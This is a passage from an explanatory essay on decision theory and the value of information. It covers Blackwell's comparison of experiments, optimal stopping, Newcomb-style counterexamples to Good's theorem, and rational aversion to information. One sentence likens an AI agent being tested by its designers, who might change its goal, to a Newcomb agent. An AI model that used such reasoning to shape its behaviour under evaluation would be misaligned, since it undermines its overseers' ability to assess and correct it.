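Conversely, if experiment B is not a garbling of experiment A, at least one possible agent would rather have B. To see why, an experiment can be written as a table giving the probability of each result in each state. The tables that an agent can produce by garbling A form a convex set, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If B's table lies outside this set, a flat surface separates the table from the set. The coefficients of that surface serve as payoffs (weighted by the prior) for a decision problem in which B is worth strictly more than A.

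Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved the easy direction in general and the hard direction for two states. It took the idea of comparing experiments across all decisions from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, and left open whether the two orderings always agree. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with proving that they do for experiments with finitely many results, and gives a new proof without that restriction.

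Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked. Suppose a *flaw test* passes every good venture and half of the bad ones, while a *merit test* passes half of the good ventures and none of the bad ones. Failing the flaw test proves a venture is bad, and passing the merit test proves it is good. Adding noise to either test can't produce the proof that the other provides, so neither is a garbling of the other.

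| Loss from launching a bad venture | Value of flaw test | Value of merit test |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24 | 18 |
| 200 | 20 | 30 |

With the original payoffs, the agent prefers the flaw test, which never leads it to miss a good venture. If the loss from a bad launch rises to 200, it prefers the merit test, which never leads it to launch a bad one. Blackwell showed that when there are two states, comparing tests always means comparing these two kinds of error.

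Poh and Horvitz derive a way to rank pieces of information without calculating their values. If a rival affects the launch agent's profit only by changing whether the venture is good, then learning about the rival can't be worth more than learning about the venture itself. In the earlier café example, knowing for certain whether there is a rival would be worth 21.6, compared with 48 for knowing whether the venture is good. Asking about a more remote cause, such as the rival, therefore makes sense only if the answer costs less than asking about the venture directly.

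### Why the values of two tests don't add up

An 80% test is worth 26.4, but two of them can't be worth 52.8, because even perfect information is worth only 48. If the tests' errors are independent, conflicting results cancel out and the agent launches, as it would have done without testing. It holds back only if both results are unfavourable, so the two tests together are worth 0.256 × 120 − 0.024 × 100 = 28.32, which is only 1.92 more than one test.

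Two 55% tests, by contrast, are each worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 0.121 × 120 − 0.1215 × 100 = 2.37, because the agent holds back if both are unfavourable. An agent that valued the two tests separately would refuse both, even if the pair cost only 1.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call two pieces of information *substitutes* if each is worth less once the agent has the other, and *complements* if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when they are close together, and the commuter needs both numbers to know whether they are.

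Whether signals are substitutes depends on the decision as well as on the information. Chen and Waggoner looked for non-trivial signals that are substitutes in every decision problem, with largely negative results. A designer also can't always find a decision that makes given signals substitutes. For example, suppose a venture is good exactly when two fair coins, tossed separately, land the same way up. Seeing one coin is worthless for any decision about the venture, but seeing both reveals whether the venture is good.

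The difference matters to an agent choosing among many possible tests on a fixed budget. If the tests are substitutes, fast algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best achievable value. If they are complements, Chen and Waggoner prove that no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction without evaluating exponentially many combinations. An agent that checks tests one at a time can miss a valuable pair, and checking every combination soon becomes impossible as the list grows.

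### When to stop testing

An agent that can see each result before paying for the next test should plan for what it will do after each one. Let W(p) be the expected utility of following the best plan when the venture is good with probability p, not counting money already spent. If each test costs c, then

W(p) = max(φ(p), −c + Σₑ P(e) · W(pₑ))

As before, φ(p) is the expected utility of the best act available now, and pₑ is the probability after result e. The agent stops when the first term is at least as large as the second.

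Suppose the launch agent can buy any number of independent 80% tests for 8 each. Each favourable result multiplies the odds that the venture is good by 4, and each unfavourable one divides them by 4, so only the difference between the two counts matters.

| Favourable minus unfavourable results | Probability of a good venture | Best step | W(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.09 | Hold back | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | Test again | 3.6 |
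| 0 | 0.60 | Test | 32 |
| +1 | 0.86 | Launch | 68.6 |

The best plan is to launch once favourable results outnumber unfavourable ones by one, and to give up once unfavourable results lead by two. This yields 32 after costs, compared with 30.4 for buying a single test and 12 for launching immediately.

When deciding whether to buy another test, an agent has to consider the tests that might follow it as well as what that test is worth alone. In this example, after one unfavourable result, a single further test is worth only 4.4, which is less than its price. The agent should still buy it, because a favourable result would bring the probability back to 0.6, where more testing is worth the price. The same is true of the noisy signals that Halpern and Pass describe. If each signal is right 60% of the time, one signal gives a 60% chance of guessing correctly, two give no improvement, and three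 raise it to 64.8%. Halpern and Pass are right that a careful agent eventually stops reading, but an agent that considers only the next signal can stop too early.

They also use stopping to explain how people with access to the same evidence can end up disagreeing. Suppose one agent starts at 0.6 and another at 0.27, both follow the plan in the table, and the results are favourable, unfavourable, unfavourable. The first agent launches after one result and never looks at the others. The second reads all three and gives up. Both update correctly and stop at the right time given their starting beliefs, but the first ends at 0.86 and the second at 0.09.

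### Paying for thought

Calculation has a cost too. Halpern and Pass imagine an agent who can win money by correctly saying whether a large number is prime, or take a small sure payment for saying "pass". In one version, a correct answer pays 10, passing pays 1, and running past a time limit subtracts 10 from the payoff. If the agent's method is reliable, calculating is worthwhile only if the agent thinks it has at least a one-in-ten chance of finishing in time.

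In their general model, the agent chooses a program, and its utility depends on both the program's output and the resources it uses. The agent may be unsure what the program will output or how long it will take, even though mathematics fixes both. Half of a safe's combination can therefore have value in this model, though it has no value under the standard formula. Suppose opening the safe is worth 10 and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, which gives it about a one in a million chance of success. If it learns the first 20 binary digits, it is certain to succeed, so those digits are worth almost 10.

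The model can also make sense of some behaviour that looks lazy. Halpern and Pass cite a study of Harvard professors in which those already enrolled in a health plan were much less likely than new colleagues to choose a newly offered one. Someone with an acceptable plan may reasonably decide that comparing the alternatives isn't worth the effort. But the model doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, because finding the best program may itself take a lot of thought, and someone has to decide how much of that to do.

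Blackwell's theorem helps separate the value of new information from the value of help in using information one already has. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply it to explanations of an AI model's predictions, such as a list of the X-ray features that most influenced a diagnosis. An explanation computed from the X-ray and the prediction is a garbling of the two, so it is worth nothing to an ideal agent that already has both. The explanation can still help a doctor who can't extract everything the X-ray contains, but Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

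### Buying information unseen

So far the agent has known what experiment it was buying. But someone buying an existing report often can't judge it without reading it, and once they have read it, they have no reason to pay. Economists call this the *buyer's inspection paradox*.

A report's value can be very different before and after inspection. If an 80% test comes out unfavourable, launching has an expected utility of −60, so the report saves the launch agent 60. A favourable report saves it nothing, because it would have launched anyway. An unfavourable report has probability 0.44, so the expected saving is 0.44 × 60 = 26.4, which is the report's value before inspection. Paying each report's value on inspection is therefore fair on average, but a seller who can choose which reports to offer will look for unfavourable ones.

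*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) builds on an earlier proposal called the Information Bazaar, in which a large language model reads a report for the buyer and decides whether to purchase it. The buyer sees only what the model purchases, so a seller can allow inspection without giving the information away.

Inspection doesn't solve the whole problem, because the seller may know something that would make the report less impressive. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1. A claim raises this to 0.4, but the claim with further context raises it only to 0.2. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities, the claim alone is worth about 0.31 by their formula, and the claim with its context about 0.04. A seller paid by this measure will leave the context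 out. Human raters create the same incentive when training an AI system if they score a persuasive answer without the facts that would undercut it.

The proposed remedy is to let other sellers offer information about the information. The buyer's model might inspect a claim, then a criticism of the claim, then a reply to the criticism, up to a fixed depth. It must also keep the information it buys during this process. Suppose the buyer is choosing between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that boiling removes the toxin. If the model uses the second fact only to decide whether to buy the first, the buyer still won't know about boiling when choosing a meal, and will settle for rice.

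Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that an agent that doesn't yet know the offers can expect to do at least as well with their *Recursive Inspection Protocol* as with any other protocol that lets it use only the information it pays for. They also built a server that runs the protocol. The proof assumes that buyers and sellers start from the same probabilities. It takes for granted only that a seller made a claim, not that the claim is true, so a buyer who misjudges how often sellers mislead can still pay too much.

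## The case for declining information when learning changes the situation

In every calculation so far, surveying the market has not affected the venture's chance of being good. Suppose instead that competitors notice the survey and start developing rival products, which lowers that chance from 0.6 to 0.4. The survey is as accurate as before and costs nothing. But running it and launching only after a favourable result now has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.3 × 120 = 10.4. Launching at once has an expected utility of 12, so the agent should launch without running the survey.

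This example violates act-state independence, which Good's theorem assumes. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of slides from a summer school on probability, gives a version without competitors. An agent wins 1 if it correctly guesses which of two states is true, and one of them has probability 0.75. It could first observe a variable unrelated to the states, but deciding to observe it would lower that probability to 0.60. The result can't help the agent guess, so the value of the observation is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15.

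The act can also affect the state. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student deciding whether to study for an exam takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as her states. She reasons that not studying is better in both, because it is more fun whether or not she passes. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Decision theorists agree about her case, but they disagree about acts that are evidence for a state without influencing it.

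### Evidential and causal decision theory

*Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome by the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

An evidential agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had performed. Richard Jeffrey developed evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

In *causal decision theory*, the states k are facts that the agent can't influence, and each keeps its present probability whichever act the agent is considering:

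C(a) = Σₖ P(k) · U(a, k)

Here U(a, k) averages over the effects act a might have if k is true. For the student, k could be the difficulty of the exam, and U would include her chance of passing an exam of that difficulty with and without studying. Both theories can therefore recommend that she study.

They conflict in *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and treat dollars as utility.

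| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An evidential agent reasons that if it takes only the opaque box, that box is full with probability 0.99, for an expected payoff of 990,000. If it takes both boxes, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, for an expected payoff of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. It therefore takes only the opaque box, and would do the same with any predictor who was right more than 50.05% of the time.

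A causal agent reasons that the money is already in place. Whatever probability p it gives to the opaque box being full, it expects 1,000,000p from taking that box alone and 1,000,000p + 1,000 from taking both, so it takes both.

### Paying not to see

Suppose the agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing. The predictor knew about this offer and foresaw what the agent would do after looking. Skyrms uses this version of the problem to show that Good's theorem fails for evidential agents.

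Once an evidential agent has seen what is in the box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Taking both boxes is then better by 1,000 whatever it saw, so it takes both. But the predictor will very probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. The agent therefore expects 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 if it looks, compared with 990,000 if it doesn't look and takes one box, so it would pay up to 979,000 not to look.

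Good's formula gives a very different answer if the agent applies it mechanically. An agent that plans to refuse the offer and take one box is 99% confident that the box is full. If it also uses 99% as its probability of seeing a full box, the formula gives looking first a value of 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000, which is 1,000 more than the value of not looking. Schwarz points out that this can't be right, because the probability of a full box is 0.99 only for an agent that isn't going to look.

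A causal agent loses nothing by looking, because it takes both boxes anyway. Someone who thinks rational agents should always accept free information can therefore treat this case as evidence against evidential theory. An evidential agent can reply that those who refuse to look leave with far more money on average. Causal theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding a disposition to choose badly, and that anyone facing a full box would still do better by taking both. The option to look doesn't settle this dispute, because the two sides already disagree about whether agents should base their choice on its correlation with the prediction.

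Some defenders of evidential theory hoped to show that it recommends taking both boxes. Once an agent is sure it will take one box, it already has the evidence that choice provides, so taking both should now look better. Its original decision would not be *ratifiable*, meaning it would no longer look best once the agent took account of having made it. Skyrms replies that an evidential agent has no reason to recalculate. Recalculating would lead it to take both boxes, which is evidence that they contain less money, so it would refuse this information for the same reason that it refuses the peek.

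### Causal agents that decline to look

Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory, provided the experiment's results affect the agent's choice only by changing its probabilities for the states. But the act of looking can itself be evidence for a state it has no tendency to cause. In *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, Maher (1990) calls such acts *symptomatic* and shows that they can lead agents who follow causal decision theory to turn down free observations.

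In an example from Schwarz, an agent can take a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she expected it not to. The other box is empty. The agent starts 50% confident that she expected it to look.

If a causal agent doesn't look, it takes the white box, which has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 2 = 1 by its present probabilities. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor expected it to look, so it takes the black box, which is worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by its present probabilities. The agent therefore prefers not to look. Learning that it has looked changes its choice, regardless of the weather.

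An evidential agent would also refuse to look, because it expects about 1 if it looks and about 2 if it doesn't. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer evidential theory.

The causal agent could avoid the loss by committing in advance to taking the white box, if it were able to. Looking and not looking would then both be worth 1. This fits Maher's other result, that causal decision theory never recommends against a free observation if the agent controls its future choices. But it isn't clear that the agent should want this control. If it commits to the white box and then looks, it will almost certainly get nothing, because the predictor will have predicted that it would look and put the money in the black box.

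The answer changes if decisions must be ratifiable. Suppose the agent looks. The black box then probably contains $1, which the agent will take, whereas if it had not looked, it would have ended up with the empty white box. Looking is therefore ratifiable. Not looking is also ratifiable, by the same reasoning with the boxes reversed. The requirement therefore removes the objection to looking but doesn't give the agent a reason to look.

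Schwarz gives another case, in which the agent's choice is itself evidence of where the money is. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no information about them, and puts $1 in that box. Someone who has seen where the money is then offers the agent a note naming the box, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is correct. If the agent doesn't read the note, it can expect to get the dollar, because it will take the box the psychologist predicted. If it reads the note, it will take the box named there and can expect only $0.90.

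Good's formula doesn't account for this because it sets the value of an uninformed choice equal to the expected utility of the best act, calculated from the agent's present probabilities. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which box it would take. Each box then has an expected utility of 0.50, so the formula gives the note a value of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. But the uninformed choice is actually worth 1, so the note is worth 0.90 − 1 = −0.10.

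### Making an act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow reject Good's advice on other grounds. Their counterexamples don't require a predictor, and they hold whether the agent follows evidential or causal decision theory.

One example involves a clock with no markings and a single hand that points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. An agent that glances at the clock learns the hand's position to within one. If the hand is at 53, for example, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. For 60 cents each, the agent can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd or a bet that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, it gives each bet a 50% chance of winning, so it buys neither.

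If the agent looks when the hand is at 53, three positions remain possible, and two of them are even. It therefore gives the even bet a 2/3 probability of winning, buys it and loses 60 cents. If the hand is at an even position, the agent buys the odd bet and loses 60 cents. It can work this out beforehand, so it should refuse to look.

Ahmed and Salow say that the agent doesn't know exactly what its evidence is. If it did, it could work out the hand's exact position, since only a hand at 53 would leave it with the evidence "52, 53 or 54". As in Pettigrew's earlier example, the possible pieces of evidence overlap, so they don't form the partition that Good's proof requires.

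If the agent puts more weight on the middle position, giving the three positions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it buys the winning bet and looking is worthwhile. But if it gives each outer position a probability above 0.25, looking is a mistake at some price for the bets. It is uncertain whether real perception ever works this way. Ahmed and Salow think the possibility is enough, because a supposedly obvious principle shouldn't depend on whether it does.

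Their other counterexample uses preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them would also rather have $1 million for certain than a 10% chance of $5 million with an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose a ticket numbered 1 to 100 decides each lottery, and the two options in each choice differ only if the number is 11 or below. Anyone who learns that it is 11 or below then faces the same choice in both cases: $1 million for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Whichever they now prefer, in one of the two cases they will be willing to take the option they originally rejected. No expected-utility maximiser has this pattern of preferences, so the example challenges Good's account of rationality but doesn't show that his theorem fails for the agents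 it covers.

Ahmed and Salow instead propose *Conditionality*, the principle that an agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Suppose an agent must bet on heads or tails and can make its bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. It can bet on heads either way, bet on tails either way, bet on heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or do the reverse. These four options include both of the original bets, so the best of them must be at least as good as the best original bet. This argument assumes only that the agent can rank its options consistently.

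The agent never has to learn the answer. The launch agent could program a computer to launch only if the market survey is favourable, and get the full expected utility of 33.6 without reading the survey. In the clock example, the agent could program the computer to bet on odd when the middle of the three positions is odd and on even otherwise, and would win 40 cents every time. An evidential agent in Newcomb's problem could program the computer to take one box whatever was inside.

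An agent can make its act depend on an answer by looking first, but this leaves the choice to its later self. Ahmed and Salow conclude that looking first is rational only when the later self would choose as the present self would have programmed it to. This rule is more careful than Good's, but it still assumes that the agent can "freely" make its act depend on the answer. If someone else knows that the agent can do this, they may change what they do.

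### A game in which the informed player loses

An example from the game theorist Martin Osborne, which Wheeler and SIPTA both discuss, shows how much this can matter. Row chooses T or B, and Column chooses L, M or R at the same time. Each of two states has probability 1/2, and neither player knows which is true. The table lists Row's payoff first. Osborne's game has an adjustable number, and the table uses the value most favorable to an informed Column.

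| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Row plays T | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| State 1, Row plays B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Row plays T | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Row plays B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If Row plays B, an uninformed Column gets 2 from L and an average of 1.5 from either M or R. If Row plays T, Column gets 1 from L and an average of 0.75 from either M or R. Column therefore plays L whatever it expects Row to do. Row anticipates this and plays B, so each gets 2.

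Suppose Column learns the state and Row knows that Column has learned it. Column's best choice is R in state 1 and M in state 2, whatever Row does. Against either choice, Row gets 1 from T and 0 from B, so it plays T. Row ends up with 1 and Column with 1.5, so both are worse off than when neither knew the state. For other values of Osborne's adjustable number, Column does even worse.

If Row kept playing B, learning the state would raise Column's payoff from 2 to 3. But Row switches to T, so Column gets only 1.5. Game Theory 101, a teaching website, explains that ignorance can make a cooperative strategy credible. Row can count on Column to play L only if Column doesn't know the state.

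Conditionality has the same problem. A machine that let Column's choice depend on the state would do as much harm as learning the state, provided Row knew that Column had the machine.

Being able to see another player's move can leave a player worse off. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point to games in which moving first is an advantage. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and its price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm can see the first one's output before choosing, the first produces 6, knowing that the second's best response is 3. The first then earns 18 and the second 9. The second firm would rather not see the first one's output, or at least would rather the first firm thought it couldn't.

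### Public news and insurance

News can also harm people if it arrives before they have had a chance to insure each other. Economists call this problem the *Hirshleifer effect*. The tutorial *value of information games* traces the study of harmful information to the economist Jack Hirshleifer's work in 1971.

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. One farmer will harvest 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry year, and another will harvest the reverse. Each farmer's utility is the square root of what they have, so both dislike risk. If they agree to split the harvest equally, each gets 50 for certain, which has a utility of about 7.07.

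If a perfectly accurate public forecast arrives before the two farmers sign an agreement to share their harvests, the one about to have a good harvest won't sign. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore has an even chance of ending up with 100 or nothing, which gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The forecast doesn't change the total harvest, but both farmers would pay to delay it until after they had signed.

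The same forecast might also help them grow more. If it let the lucky farmer harvest more than 200, each farmer's expected utility would exceed 0.5 × √200 ≈ 7.07, and both would prefer to hear it even without insurance. Public news before trading therefore does harm only when the insurance people lose is worth more to them than the improvement in their decisions.

### Learning in secret and zero-sum games

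In all these games, the informed player does worse because others respond to what it knows, or to what they think it knows. If Column learned the state secretly, Row would still play B and Column would get 3. A firm that secretly saw its rival produce 4 would produce 4 itself and earn the usual 16.

Secrecy would also help one of the farmers. Suppose only the farmer who does well in wet years sees the forecast. This farmer refuses to share if the year will be wet and agrees to share if it will be dry, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07 = 8.54. The other farmer gets nothing in a wet year and half of the harvest in a dry one, for an expected utility of only 3.54.

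But this works only while the other farmer suspects nothing. If the other farmer knew about the forecast, they would take an offer to share as a sign of a dry year and refuse, leaving both farmers at 5. Wheeler describes a similar problem from George Akerlof's 1970 study of the used-car market. Buyers know that a dealer can tell good cars from bad ones, so they may refuse to pay the price of a good car. Dealers can address this by offering a warranty, but it would also help if they knew as little about the cars as their customers.

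Newcomb's problem has the same structure, except that the predictor responds before the agent looks. If she expected the agent to take one box and didn't know it would get a chance to look, the agent would probably see a million dollars and take both boxes. Its expected payoff would be 991,000, the figure that Good's formula gave earlier. The formula is right only if the predictor doesn't foresee the look. An agent being tested by its designers is in a similar position if they will see the result and might respond by changing its goal.

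In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, extra information can't hurt the player who has it, even if the opponent knows the player has it. The player can ignore the information and use its old strategy, so the most it can guarantee itself, whatever the opponent does, can't fall. In a finite zero-sum game where players can randomise, this guaranteed amount is also what the player gets when both play optimally, so information can't lower that either.

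In Osborne's game, learning the state raises the payoff Column can guarantee but lowers the payoff Column actually gets. An uninformed Column can guarantee only 1, by playing L, while an informed Column can guarantee 1.5. Column's original payoff of 2 depended on Row choosing to cooperate, and Row has no reason to do so once Column is informed.

### Do these cases refute Good's theorem?

The disagreement is partly about what the theorem states. If it is the inequality Good proved, whose assumptions include independence, then none of these cases refutes it. Ahmed and Salow accept the proof but argue that its premises are too controversial for the conclusion to be a platitude. SIPTA likewise explains Osborne's game as a case where one of the premises is false. Skyrms thinks the theorem holds in causal decision theory but fails in evidential decision theory. Maher's result qualifies the claim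 about causal decision theory.

Schwarz's criticism goes further. He thinks that Good's formula for an informed choice is a shortcut that doesn't follow from Savage's theory, and that Skyrms's repair is probably fallacious too. His cases with the window and the note do show that the theorem requires more than that looking has no effect on the states. It also requires that neither the look nor the later choice is evidence about them. This condition excludes the predictor cases, but it also leaves the theorem covering fewer decisions than Good's wording suggests.

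Schwarz also gives an example that doesn't involve a predictor. Reading a crime novel's plot summary reveals the villain and spoils the novel. The summary changes the value of reading the novel, so it isn't free information in the sense used here. Schwarz concludes more generally that someone who learns an answer also learns that they now know it, which can matter separately from the answer itself. Knowing that one knows makes no difference in most business decisions, because a product's sales don't depend on what its maker knows about them unless somebody else finds out.

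Wheeler reports that defenders of Good often say every apparent exception involves a hidden cost. This fits the survey that alerts competitors, where looking makes the venture less likely to succeed. It doesn't fit the agent at the window, since looking changes neither what is in the boxes nor what the contents are worth. If anything that makes an agent prefer ignorance counts as a cost, the theorem can't be wrong, but no one can use it to decide whether to look. It is more useful to ask separately whether looking has a cost and whether looking is correlated with the states or with what other people will do.

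Osborne thinks extra information can hurt players in games but not a person deciding alone, who can always ignore it. Wheeler calls this the received view and rejects it. SIPTA's guessing example supports Wheeler, because its agent has no opponent and still does worse by looking at the information.

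## The case for declining information when the agent cannot rely on its later choice

An agent may have reason to decline free information even if nobody else will respond to it and looking is not evidence about anything else. If the agent looks first, its later self will make the choice, and the agent may expect that self to choose an act the agent now considers worse.

This can't happen in the setting Good had in mind. Before the launch agent runs the 80% test, its best plan is to launch only if the result is favourable. Once it sees the result, it will want to follow that plan. Ye shows in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that the plan and the later choice always agree if the agent maximises expected utility, conditionalises, and learns which member of a partition is true. Conditionalising on a result only rescales the probabilities of the states that remain possible, so it doesn't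 change how the acts rank across those states.

If any of these conditions fails, the later choice can differ from the plan. Decision theorists call an agent *sophisticated* if it predicts its later choices and takes them as given when it decides what to do now. If such an agent predicts that it would choose badly after getting the information, it may decline it.

### Doubts about updating

Skyrms's prisoner expects a worm in his brain to reverse whatever he observes, so he has an obvious reason not to look. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that ordinary rational agents are in a milder version of the same position. Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalise, and even an agent that always does so can lack that certainty.

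Suppose the launch agent gives probability ε to acting on the 80% test backwards, launching after an unfavourable result and holding back after a favourable one. Acting on the test correctly is worth 38.4 and acting on it backwards is worth −26.4, so running the test is worth

(1 − ε) × 38.4 − ε × 26.4 = 38.4 − 64.8ε

This is less than the 12 expected from launching at once if ε is above about 41%, so an agent would have to be very unsure of itself to refuse such a good test. But for a test that is 56% accurate, which is worth only 0.48 to an agent that is sure to use it correctly, the threshold is about 3.7%. The threshold falls to zero as the test's accuracy approaches 55.6%, where the test becomes worthless.

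In Neth's simplest example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be flipped twice. She can bet on heads or tails for the second flip, winning $1 or losing $2, or she can decline to bet. Before deciding, she may look at the first flip. The flips are independent, so looking can't help her. But if she looks, with probability ε she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% sure that the second flip will differ from the first. She will then take a bet that she now values at −$0.50. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, and she should refuse to look however small ε is.

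The information can also be relevant. In another version, Ann doesn't know the coin's bias, and seeing heads should raise her probability of heads on the second flip from 1/2 to 2/3. A bet that wins or loses $1 would then be worth $0.33 to her. A bet that wins $2 or loses $10 would be worth −$2, but she might overreact to the first flip and take it. If she overreacts with probability ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is above 1/7. (Neth has her overreact to a probability of 0.9, at which the two bets come out equal, so the example needs a slightly larger overreaction.)

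In these calculations, Neth replaces the "max" in Good's formula with a prediction of what the agent will do:

V(E) = Σₑ P(e) · Σₐ P(choose a | e) · EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

This formula is the same as Good's if the agent is certain to conditionalise and then choose the best act. Otherwise the value of information can be negative. The formula assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is actually best. This excludes hunches that tend to be right, which also depart from conditionalisation but could improve the agent's choices. Neth proves that, under this assumption, doubts about updating can never raise the value of information.

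Neth also proves that any positive probability of failing to conditionalise makes some free information worth refusing. The proof constructs a bet that the agent will accept only if it updates wrongly. For example, a favourable result on the 80% test should raise the launch agent's probability of a good venture to about 0.86. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent will instead raise it to 0.95, and that the agent is offered a side bet that wins 1 if the venture is good, loses 9 if it is bad, and is void if the test is unfavourable. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of a good venture is above 0.9. By the agent's present probabilities, taking the bet has an expected value of 0.48 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = −0.24. Since a favourable result has a 1% chance of leading the agent to take it, running the test is worth 0.01 × −0.24 = −0.0024 if the side bet is the only decision at stake.

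The theorem guarantees only that there is some such decision, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The loss here is tiny, and the same agent should still run the test before deciding whether to launch. In practice, the agent has to weigh how much the information could improve its choice against how badly it might misuse that information.

Neth gives several reasons why a rational agent should have these doubts. Whether it will conditionalise is an empirical question, and a stroke or a drug could prevent it from doing so. Psychologists have found that people often neglect prior probabilities, and anyone who knows this has some reason to expect the same of themselves. An agent that assigns zero probability to failing and conditionalises can never come to suspect itself, even after learning that it has taken a drug that impairs reasoning. Neth adds that AI agents can also malfunction, and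 that a model of AI systems that defer to humans relies on information never having negative value.

An agent could also be sure that it will be rational but unsure what rationality requires. Neth cites Igor Douven's argument that a rule favouring the best explanation sometimes reaches the truth faster than conditionalisation. Someone who takes this argument seriously may give some probability to using Douven's rule later.

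None of this conflicts with the proof based on condition (M), which requires the agent to trust its later probabilities. Ann violates that condition because her current probability for tails, given that she will later be 90% sure of tails, is still 1/2. This leaves her open to guaranteed losses, but she could reply that her doubts are well founded and that she can avoid the losses by refusing the bets, just as she refuses to look.

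Neth thinks such doubts explain some familiar practices. A patient may avoid a blood test because seeing a marker rise within the normal range would worry them into further tests they don't need. Teachers mark essays without seeing names because they might give too much weight to a student's earlier grades. It can also make sense to avoid a manipulative person who says only true things. Neth acknowledges rival explanations, such as a dislike of bad news, but overreaction seems plausible in all three cases.

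### Not knowing what one has learned

An agent can also misuse information because it doesn't know exactly what information it has. Philosophers who think an agent can be in this position are called *externalists* about evidence. Their standard example is the unmarked clock, where an agent that glances at the clock and conditionalises buys a losing bet every time. Ye gives a version with only four positions, so when the hand is at 1, the agent's evidence is "4, 1 or 2". The bets are the same as in the standard example, and each wins 40 cents or loses 60.

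According to Ye, Nilanjan Das takes the failure of Good's principle in such cases as a reason to reject the claim that free evidence is always valuable. Ye instead attributes the failure to how the agent updates. When the evidence doesn't form a partition, conditionalising on it isn't the method that the agent would expect beforehand to give the most accurate probabilities, so it is not surprising that it also leads to bad bets.

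A different rule, proposed by J. Dmitri Gallow, avoids the loss. The agent conditionalises on the fact that it is updating on a certain piece of evidence, instead of on the evidence itself. Suppose that when the hand is at 1, the agent correctly takes its evidence to be "4, 1 or 2" with probability 0.8, but mistakes it for the evidence it would get at 2 or at 4 with probability 0.1 each. The other positions work the same way. If the agent conditionalises on what it takes its evidence to be, it loses an average of 40 cents. Under Gallow's rule, an agent that takes its evidence to be "4, 1 or 2" gives position 1 a probability of 0.8 and each of its neighbours 0.1. It therefore buys the bet on odd, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20 cents.

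An externalist could object that this rule requires knowledge the agent lacks. If the agent can respond differently to each of the four possible readings, it seems to know which one it has. Ye replies that a plan can respond to whatever guides the agent's action, such as what the agent takes its evidence to be, instead of the evidence itself. The agent can follow such a plan without knowing that it is doing so.

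This reply seems right about which plans an agent can follow, but the agent also has to know how often it misreads its evidence. If it were 80% reliable but thought it was only 20% reliable, Gallow's rule would mislead it too.

*The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) gives another way to keep Good's theorem when observations are merely unclear. It represents such an observation by its likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the observation is in different states. It extends the theorem to agents that update on these ratios with a variant of a rule Judea Pearl proposed.

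### Infinitely many possible results

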